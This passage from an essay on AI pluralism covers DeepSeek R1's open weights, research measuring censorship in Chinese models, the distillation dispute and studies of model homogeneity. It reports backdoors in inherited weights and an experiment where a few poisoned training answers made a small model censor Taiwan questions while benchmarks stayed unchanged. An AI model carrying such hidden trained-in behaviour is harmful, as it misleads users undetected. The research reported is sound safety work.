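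Technical secrecy can still weaken dissent. Someone who believes that AI development is dangerously fast needs evidence of its speed, and the best evidence is often confidential. An employee who has seen it may be allowed to say he is alarmed but not to explain why. Outside critics can speak freely, but the company can always answer that they have not seen the data.

Some moral arguments do spread between the two countries. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, met the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others in Shanghai, where they called for international action to keep advanced AI under human control. This serious argument about values spread through friendships among scientists, but it was also one the participants could repeat at home without getting into trouble.

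## DeepSeek and the movement of AI models across borders

A company can also send AI across a border by publishing the model itself. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek put the weights of its R1 model online for anyone to download. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before giving a final answer, and it came close to OpenAI's best reasoning models at a much lower cost. Investors panicked, and according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day, the largest such loss in American corporate history.

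Unlike Galileo's books, which left a country that had banned them, R1 left China with some of the country's censorship built in. It would not discuss the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.

### What the file supplies

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. DeepSeek developed R1 from its V3 model, and each has 671 billion weights, which fill about 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Anyone with a copy of R1's weights and enough computing power can use the model privately, without an internet connection, and train it further to change its behaviour. DeepSeek cannot see their questions or take the copy back.

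Anyone who downloads the R1 file still needs a computer that can run it. An ordinary laptop, with perhaps 16 gigabytes of memory, cannot, so most people use R1 through somebody else's service. DeepSeek also did not release the training data, so outsiders cannot check what the model learned from. The model's knowledge ends where its training data ends, and a user who wants a newer model depends on DeepSeek to publish one.

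| | Book printed abroad | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Each copy costs paper and labour | Copies cost almost nothing |
| Use | The reader needs to know the language | The user needs computing power |
| Inspection | A critic can read every page | Nobody can read the numbers, so critics have to test the answers |
| Alteration | A printer has to set a new edition | Anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model |
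| Privacy | The author never learns who reads it | The developer never sees the questions if users run the model themselves |
| Recall | Impossible once copies have spread | Impossible once copies have spread |
| Updates | A new edition | A new release, if the developer chooses to make one |
| Sources | Readers can look up the works cited | The training data usually stays secret |

The most important difference is probably that a book is easier to inspect in full than a model. A Dutch official could read all of Spinoza's *Treatise* in a few days, but a developer in Nairobi who downloads a Chinese model won't see its output on Taiwan without thinking to ask about it.

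According to *Inherited Weights* (2026), developers who build on another company's model inherit its knowledge, cultural assumptions, licence terms and tokenizer, the fixed scheme by which it splits text into pieces. They may also inherit hidden flaws, such as a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Renaming the model changes none of this, and further training changes relatively little of what is in the weights. Training a model on new facts also makes it more likely to invent things.

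### What R1 would not discuss

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) showed that R1's restrictions are in the weights, so they remain when someone runs the model on a private computer. The researchers took sensitive subjects from an archive of articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, and collected questions on them from Reddit, Twitter and an OpenAI model. They discarded any question that one of three American models flagged as harmful, because many models refuse questions such as how to make a bomb for reasons unrelated to Chinese censorship. From the rest, they kept 10,030 English questions that R1 had censored.

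In 97.3% of these cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer praising China or its government. Asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, it answered that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. In the other 2.7%, it refused to answer.

The researchers chose these questions because R1 censors its answers to them, so the collection cannot show how often R1 censors in general. They also ran a fairer test, with 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. On 66 of the subjects, R1 censored its answers to all 30 questions. Its lowest rate was two-thirds, on the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to China's famine of 1959 to 1961.

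Naseh and colleagues then translated the 10,030 questions. R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. R1's answers vary between attempts, and every question had already produced a censored answer once, so some drop would be expected even in the original language. But the rate hardly dropped in Chinese, so language probably explains most of the drop in Korean and Farsi. DeepSeek may have put less effort into restricting answers in Farsi.

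### Perplexity's R1 1776

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, published a modified version of R1 called R1 1776, after the year of the Declaration of Independence. Its staff identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts in several languages and trained the model to answer them. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test of more than 1,000 examples in which human annotators and AI models judged whether the answers were evasive.

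Naseh and colleagues put their own 10,030 questions to R1 1776 and found no refusals or scripted answers. But they had also found a way to make the original R1 answer most of the same questions without retraining it. When they had other AI models compare the two for accuracy, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the original R1's answers higher in 58% of cases, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 62.5%. According to GPT-4.1, for example, R1 1776 had wrongly described the democracy activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests. AI judges also make mistakes, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

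The original R1 evidently still contained much of the information it left out of its answers. DeepSeek's training had mostly kept the model from using that information without erasing it, whereas a censor who cuts a page out of a book destroys the text in that copy.

### How often Chinese and Western models refuse

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions were drawn from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on social media. Each model received each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

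Inaccurate answers were a problem as well as refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

Pan and Xu considered whether Chinese training data, rather than government rules, could explain the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models. If so, the models should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models' lower overall quality does not fully explain it. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before China's main AI regulations took effect, though its university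 origins could also explain its openness. Pan and Xu say that none of this proves the regulations caused the refusals.

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for omissions by comparing R1's reasoning with its final answers. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from the same archive of deleted articles that Naseh and colleagues used. DeepSeek's service blocked the answer or left it blank for 12 topics (1.9%). For another 72 (about 11%), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of the topic's key words. None of this happened with 20 harmless topics, but 20 is too few to rule out chance. Even if R1 dropped 11% of all topics regardless of content, a sample of 20 would contain no cases about one time in ten (0.89^20 ≈ 0.10).

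The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's models and reported in September 2025 that they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek's V3.1 did so in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones on one set of questions. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on a larger set of questions. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the official talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic.

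CAISI is not neutral. Its announcement of the DeepSeek results quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But CAISI's rates for DeepSeek are lower than those in the academic studies, so there is little sign that it exaggerated them.

| Test | Questions | Language | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues, R1 | 2,880 on 96 sensitive subjects | English | Over 90% censored on 86 subjects |
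| Pan and Xu, DeepSeek | 145 on Chinese politics | Chinese | About 36% refused |
| Qiu and colleagues, R1 | 646 on censored topics | Chinese | 1.9% blocked, about 11% answered without naming the topic |
| CAISI, V3.1 | One set on official narratives | Chinese, English | 12% and 5% repeated the narrative |
| CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking | A larger set on official narratives | Chinese, English | About 26% and 7% agreed with the talking points |

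The studies disagree so much about DeepSeek mainly because they counted different things. Naseh and colleagues treat a stock answer about Taiwan's place in China as censorship. Qiu and colleagues would not have flagged it, because the answer contains the word "Taiwan".

The findings also differ on whether the language of the prompt matters. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested five Chinese models on ten false claims and found almost no difference between English and Mandarin. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports the same for three Chinese chatbots in English, French and Japanese, after more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. CAISI's results for Kimi suggest a large difference between languages. NewsGuard's ten claims are too few to settle the matter, and different companies may have made different choices.

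Chinese influence also reaches American models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, reports that researchers got more Beijing-friendly answers from GPT-4o and Claude Opus in Chinese than in English. A likely reason is that much of the Chinese text available for training comes from state-controlled media. If so, a government can influence a foreign model it does not control.

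### How much censorship travels with the weights

The answer depends on when in training the censorship entered the model. After pretraining, companies post-train a model to follow instructions and decline some requests. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looked for the effects of post-training in Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The researchers trained the version from before post-training to imitate the finished version's internal activity on harmless text. The imitation carried over to other subjects, but the two versions still differed sharply on sensitive Chinese political questions. The same procedure found no such difference in Meta's Llama 2. Alibaba's post-training had therefore changed how the model handled these questions in particular.

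Refusals that a company adds this late are fairly easy to remove, as Perplexity found. A slant from the pretraining text should be harder to remove, because it affects which facts and phrases the model has learned to associate. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) therefore rejects both simple views of R1, that its censorship is a removable layer and that it is a permanent part of the model.

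For *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues at the China Media Project, a research group, tested models from ten companies, including foreign firms that had built on Chinese weights. They found none completely free of official Chinese messaging. "Uncensored" versions of DeepSeek answered questions about forbidden subjects but could still favour the official account. A Swedish government agency that counters foreign influence paid for the study.

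One of the foreign firms was Abeja, a Japanese company that built its model on Qwen2.5 and received a grant from the Japanese government. When asked in Japanese about human rights abuses in Xinjiang, the model replied in Chinese and said it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. In one answer, it said that Alibaba Cloud had developed it.

These examples are vivid, but Colville and colleagues usually asked each question only three times and do not report rates. They also found that the downloadable version of Kimi K2 Thinking stayed close to the government's line on Xinjiang, Taiwan and religious freedom, whereas CAISI rated it relatively uncensored in English. Answers to a few questions about the most disputed subjects will naturally contain more propaganda than the average answer to a long list of questions.

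Moonshot's own website gave more balanced answers than the downloaded weights on some of these subjects, because it could search the web and cite groups such as Human Rights Watch. On others, the website began an answer and then replaced it with a refusal, because it had a filter that the downloaded weights lacked.

Censorship can also be lost when one model is trained on another's output. Along with R1, DeepSeek published six smaller models, made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples from R1. Naseh and colleagues asked these models the 10,030 questions that R1 had censored, and each model censored at most 0.3% of them. This test would not have detected a subtler slant.

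The researchers then deliberately tried to pass the censorship on to another model. They added some of R1's stock answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples used for training. Ten of these answers were enough to make a small Qwen model censor 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and thirty raised this to 95.5%. The model's scores in mathematics and science barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would not have noticed the censorship. The model also began to censor Chinese subjects that the added answers had not mentioned.

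The smaller models are the closest thing here to a smuggled book. One of them has 8 billion parameters and takes up about 4 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter, which is common. A student in Shanghai could carry it on a memory stick and ask it about 1989 on an offline laptop. It would make more mistakes than R1. Nobody knows how many people in China use a model this way.

### Restrictions on both sides

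China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, three months after its launch. Its rules for public AI services, which took effect that August, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national unity or the socialist system. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025. A company in Beijing could download R1 1776 but would have little hope of registering a chatbot based on it.

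Several governments restricted DeepSeek in early 2025. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, Taiwan told government agencies not to use DeepSeek's services, and Australia banned them from federal government devices. These governments were mainly worried about security and personal data going to China, not the content of R1's answers. Those worries apply much less to a copy of R1 running on a computer in Sydney, and private citizens could still download the model's weights.

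American companies also keep Chinese users out. OpenAI blocked access to its developer interface from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere. The American government can block access too. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites a Financial Times report that Washington used export controls to temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

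Access to a hosted model is therefore much less secure than access to a published one. The company or its government can withdraw a hosted model overnight, from allies as well as rivals, but no government could withdraw the copies of R1 already on other people's computers.

### Who uses Chinese models in late 2026

DeepSeek has continued to publish its models' weights, including those of V4, its main release of 2026. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the leading American models. But some Chinese companies, including ByteDance and the voice-recognition company iFLYTEK, keep their best models closed, according to Colville and colleagues. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a company that publishes a strong model has withheld a stronger one.

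Alibaba's Qwen models spread most widely. Colville and colleagues report that Qwen was the base for 39% of the modified models that developers posted in the first half of 2025 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Qwen's total downloads there overtook those of Meta's Llama around the end of that summer. Developers have used Qwen to build a Brazilian legal research service and a chatbot for Ugandan languages. Start-ups in Kenya, Uganda and Nigeria have also built chatbots on Chinese open-weight models, and at least one of the Nigerian companies uses DeepSeek. Many Chinese licences do not require developers to disclose which model a product is built on, so customers may not know its origin, like readers who bought Spinoza's *Treatise* as a work on surgery.

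Other Chinese models have had fewer users. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same stage, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Download counts are a crude measure of use, because one engineer may download a model many times and a company may download it once to serve a million customers.

Americans use Chinese models too. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on them. Chen and Li add that nearly 200 American start-ups have asked Washington not to cut off their access. They also cite figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many models. In the first week of September 2026, Chinese models handled more text there than American ones for the nineteenth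 week in a row. These figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they reflect the choices of developers looking for a good price more than those of the public.

### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to reproduce them. The agencies accept that this is a legitimate technique, but they object that the companies broke the terms of use, got around regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations", and extracted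 billions of tokens of text. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy.

The advisory says that DeepSeek used a list of American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after R1's release in January. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but then the stated period is wrong. This inconsistency makes it harder to accept the rest of the list on trust, though it does not refute the accusation.

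China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. It said that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry also rejected the accusations.

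Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that at talks in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice. It said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitment. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason China had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered.

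The reporters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show that the practice is widespread. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and further trained a Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. American companies can hide their methods, but other developers can still gain some of the benefit by training on the answers those companies sell.

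The agencies recommend that American companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they send to suspected distillers. This might work against the companies on the list, but a researcher suspected by mistake would be paying for deliberately worse answers and might never find out.

### Does distillation spread variety or copies?

In its simplest form, distillation trains a student model with the same loss formula as pretraining, but on text written by a teacher model. The student lowers its loss by giving a high probability to the teacher's exact text, including its mistakes and evasions. If several companies train on the outputs of the same few American models, their models should grow more alike, at least on the tasks they copied. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers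 waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

But a student model copies only what is in its examples, and developers mostly choose examples that teach skills such as coding and mathematics. Models distilled from R1 learned to reason without learning to censor. According to the agencies, R1 was itself distilled from American models, yet it still gave Beijing's answers about Taiwan. Distillation seems to carry skills across borders much better than political opinions, unless someone includes the opinions on purpose.

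It can still increase variety by helping more companies build a good model. Some of them publish their weights, which people in other countries can adapt to languages and purposes that the American companies neglected. The chatbot for Ugandan languages built on Qwen is an example.

The remaining differences between Chinese and American models are less encouraging. They are most visible in answers on subjects where the Chinese government requires a particular answer, and much of the difference comes from regulation rather than independent thought. If the agencies are right about Alibaba, an American start-up that builds on a recent Qwen model may be getting back skills that originated in Claude or GPT, along with Alibaba's answers about Xinjiang.

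## Similar answers from rival companies' models

On most subjects, no government tells AI companies what their models should answer, yet Chinese and American models often give similar answers. For example, most models compare time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it. This is a problem for anyone who expects competition among AI powers to produce competing ideas. The critics Hume described were useful because neighbouring countries had different prejudices, whereas rival companies may have the same ones.

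### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much models repeat themselves and one another. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and chose 100 of them, such as writing a motto or describing a phone case, for their main test. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times, with settings that allowed its wording to vary considerably.

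To compare two answers, they used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector). Texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of vectors **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 when the vectors representing them point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

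When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between pairs of different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek's V3 scored 0.82 with a model from Alibaba and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, so its answers were about as similar to an American rival's as to a Chinese one's. In response to the request about a phone case, V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

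### Are people any more varied?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remains.

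Schaeffer and colleagues also rechecked the metaphors about time, which Jiang and colleagues had described as forming two main clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. They had a Claude model label 2,150 of the original answers and found that 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. The original description was wrong, but the answers still showed little variety. The models may have learned the river metaphor from people, who have used it since Heraclitus.

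*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 23 open-weight models with people's answers to the same prompts. It used 390 prompts in 13 languages, each with about three answers that volunteers had written for an earlier project. All three studies used the same embedding model, so their results are roughly comparable, although the prompts differed.

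| Pair of answers | Similarity | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.1–0.2 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Same request, different people | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same request, models expressing different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, different models | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same request, different models | 0.71–0.82 | Jiang and colleagues |
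| Same request, same model | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, which many of the models handled badly. Asking a different model gave more variety than asking the same one again, but less than asking another person.

The gap between models and people is about 0.09, and length may explain part of it, because the models' answers were four times as long. Davey and colleagues showed that a single model still repeats itself when every answer is cut to 500 characters, but they did not run this check on the comparison between different models. Their result has some independent support. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of AI and legal judgments, reports that Wenger and Kenett found models resembled one another more than people did on standard creativity tests, even after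 allowing for how the answers were structured.

### Is the similarity growing?

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. One test asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, such as a shoe. The average distance between answers from different companies' models (1 minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 requests from the Hivemind study, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

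Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found more mixed results using 25 measures. Between 2024 and 2026, the embedding distance between whole answers from models in five open-weight families fell by 10%. But when they matched answers sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6%, and the models' wording also grew slightly further apart. The sentence measure is probably the better guide to ideas, because it correlated more closely with human judgments of whether two answers meant the same thing (0.61, compared with 0.42 for whole answers).

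They also found that each model has its own style. Models differed most in how they opened and closed an answer, but also differed a good deal in vocabulary and use of headings. A user who switches models may therefore notice the new style and overlook that the advice is much the same.

Results like these depend heavily on how much agreement the researcher considers excessive. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reports that estimates can "virtually disappear" when the analyst makes different choices. The comparison with people is the strongest evidence of similarity because people are a natural baseline. The evidence that similarity is increasing is weaker.

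### Political differences

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) found a lot of political disagreement between models. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, without asking for opinions, in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description of a figure and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how favourable the writer seemed.

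American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. Both the language of the question and the model's country of origin affected the descriptions.

Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with equality and environmentalism, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. In China, Alibaba's model was more favourable to figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's was more favourable to those associated with central planning.

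The models in this study date from 2024, so the positions of particular companies may have changed. Each model also graded its own descriptions, so some of the differences may come from how the models grade rather than from what they wrote. But the differences between countries are large and in the expected directions, so grading probably didn't produce them all.

### Why both findings can be true

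Few of the requests people make are about contested politics. Suppose two models' answers have a similarity score of 0.80 on 95 ordinary requests and 0.40 on 5 political ones. The average is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.78, so the political disagreement barely lowers it.

Embeddings can also miss disagreement between answers. If one model wrote that Taiwan is part of China and another that Taiwan governs itself, an embedding model could well score the answers as similar because they share a subject and many words. The Hivemind studies are therefore a poor test of whether models hold different values. Buyl and colleagues' method has the opposite weakness, because it could score two descriptions as different when they are nearly identical apart from a few approving adjectives.

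Models may also acquire their politics and their general ideas at different stages of training. Bladon (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, traces geopolitical bias to post-training and finds that the language of the prompt amplifies it. This fits the earlier finding that Alibaba's post-training changed how Qwen handled sensitive Chinese questions. A company can adjust its model's answers on a few subjects and leave the rest mostly unchanged.

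An American and a Chinese model will probably give different, fairly predictable answers about Hong Kong, but they may make the same suggestions about how a city should care for its old people, even if neither government wanted that.

### Possible causes

Most large models learn from overlapping collections of web pages, such as the public archive Common Crawl. They also share the transformer design and a pretraining task. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* treats these similarities, along with overlapping tuning methods, as the likely causes of the models' similar answers.

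Qiu, Hu and colleagues compared two series of open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at three stages of post-training. The embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 after they had learned from example answers to 0.172 after training on which answers people or other models preferred, and to 0.164 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. But both series come from the Allen Institute for AI, so this is weak evidence about rival companies' models.

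Training on preferences could make models more alike by treating one good answer as the best. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to rate each of 750 answers and found that they often disagreed. They also found that reward models, which developers use to score answers in training, matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed or when the answers were about equally good. Such a reward model will often score one of several equally good answers above the others for no good reason, and models trained with similar reward models may all learn to give that answer.

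Distillation may also contribute, though Patel and colleagues say they could not separate its effect from that of shared data or methods. Finally, companies that sell to the same customers have reason to make similar products. This explanation is mostly conjecture, but Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu's model differs from Alibaba's because Baidu serves the Chinese market while Alibaba wants to compete abroad.

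Training has not removed all of the models' less common answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas hardly rose, and most users do not write such instructions.

### How too much contact can mislead a community

Several of these causes are forms of integration, which has mostly looked helpful so far. Hume saw a danger in it because, without borders, an opinion can spread everywhere before anyone checks it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman stated this worry more precisely in 2007.

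Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* adapts a model from economics to scientists, who choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Each scientist uses the method she currently thinks is better, then updates her beliefs based on her own results and those of her contacts. If everyone gives up on the new method, nobody learns anything more about it.

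A small example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. An old treatment works half the time. A new one works either 60% or 40% of the time, and the true figure is 60%. Four doctors each start with a belief of 0.7 that the new treatment is better, and each tries it on ten patients. By Bayes' rule, each doctor multiplies her odds by (0.6/0.4)^(successes − failures), counting all the results she sees. Suppose the doctors are unlucky and get only 18 successes in 40 patients. Each doctor might see all the results, or only her own and those of her two neighbours in a ring.

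| Doctor | Successes in ten | Belief if all share results | Belief in a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| B | 4 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| C | 7 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| D | 4 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

If the four doctors share all their results, their confidence in the new treatment falls below 0.5, and they all return to the old one and never discover their mistake. In the ring, Doctor A gives up the new treatment but the other three continue with it, and their later results will probably persuade her to try it again. Doctor A has less information in the ring, but the group is more likely to end up with the right treatment.

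Zollman's simulations showed the same pattern on a larger scale. Sparsely connected communities settled on the truth more often but took longer. In *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus*, Zollman (2012) later found that more contact between people with different opinions can help a group reach both agreement and truth, but does not always.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) reran the model with other values and found that sparse communication has an advantage mainly when the problem is hard, with few researchers, small experiments and methods of nearly equal quality. The example above also depends on small experiments. With ten patients each, the chance that the first round misleads all four connected doctors is about 4%, but with 100 patients each it is below one in 10,000. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that reducing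 communication is poor advice for real scientists.

### Groups that worked apart and then met

Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested a related idea on people in 2016. *Collective minds*, a review of research on social networks, describes the design. Groups of six tried to discover virtual chemical compounds at three levels, with the higher ones building on the lower. Some groups worked together throughout, while the others split into three pairs that exchanged members twice.

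The groups divided into pairs reached higher levels. In the fully connected groups, people copied whoever was doing best, so everyone soon followed the same line of discovery. The most advanced compounds needed ingredients from two different lines. Separate pairs were more likely to have explored both, and the exchanges then brought the ingredients together.

The experimenters had built a task that rewards combination. If a single line of discoveries had led to the best compound, copying the leader would presumably have been faster. Six people playing a short game also differ greatly from two countries' research communities, and none of the players had any reason to hide or forbid a discovery.

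In the simulations in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, adding links within a population always raised the highest level of development it reached, but the average payoff peaked at a moderate number of links, and the number of new traits fell steadily as links increased. *The origins of human cumulative culture* notes that full connection lowers the risk of losing knowledge but makes groups alike, while extreme fragmentation cuts them off from one another's innovations. Its example of a middle course is a community of BaYaka hunter-gatherers in Congo who together knew 32 medicinal plants, although no one person knew them all.

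The evidence against too little contact is stronger than the evidence against too much, because it comes from the careers of thousands of scientists after 1914 rather than from models and small experiments.

### Criticism and copying

Doctors A, B and D do no harm by reading C's results, but harm can begin when all four simultaneously stop testing the same treatment. This suggests that a channel is most likely to reduce variety when recipients use what they receive in place of their own work, and most likely to carry criticism when they compare it with their own work.

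Pardies's objections to Newton and Kaplan's reply to OpenAI were criticism of this kind, because in both cases the critic already had different ideas and kept them after encountering the new one. A company that trains its model on a rival's answers gets the conclusions without the evidence, and its model becomes worse at criticizing what it copied. Shared training text and similar reward models probably have the same effect, even though no idea visibly moves between companies.

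Some channels allow both copying and criticism. Published weights let outsiders examine R1's censorship, but they also give thousands of developers the same starting point. Cutting off access would prevent both, which is a bad trade-off if Rosenstock and colleagues are right.

Criticism also needs a critic who is likely to notice different things. Companies increasingly use AI models to judge other models' answers, and a judge that shares the habits of the model it is judging may approve of a stale idea because it would have given the same one. The Hivemind studies measure how similar models' answers are, and Buyl and colleagues measure how models describe politicians. Neither tests how often one company's model catches mistakes that another's misses, which would be closer to what Hume wanted from a neighbour.

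## Proposals for keeping pluralism among AI powers

Pluralism is the lasting coexistence of different views whose holders can win followers and criticise one another. Counting AI powers is a poor way to measure it, because rival companies can build models that give much the same answers. In his Nobel lecture of December 2025, Joel Mokyr asked the closely related question of what new ideas need besides competition between states.

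### Mokyr's four conditions

Mokyr (2025), in *The Past and Future of Innovation*, lists four things that matter most for producing useful knowledge:

- Society rewards potential inventors and thinkers, and does not threaten them for being eccentric or contradicting accepted views.
- The market for ideas is open and decentralised, so no single supplier or buyer of ideas has too much power.
- Creative people can live and work wherever they choose.
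- Government is neither too controlling nor too absent.

Mokyr thinks Europe increasingly met these conditions between 1450 and 1750, and that this was the main reason for its intellectual progress. The list leaves out a shared language and a postal service, though an "open" market presumably includes some means of reaching readers. It also covers conditions for innovation, so it doesn't rule out a government that rewards eccentric chemists but jails its critics.

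He thinks the first condition is the best met today, because tenure, prizes and fame reward successful thinkers far better than anything before 1900 did. He is less sure about the market for ideas, because good ideas may not drive out bad ones on social media, and people who dismiss contrary evidence can settle into two opposed camps. Having two such camps is a kind of pluralism, but neither learns from the other's criticism. On movement, he warns that foreign scientists will go elsewhere if America becomes less welcoming. That would hurt American science, but it might help pluralism if they spread across several countries.

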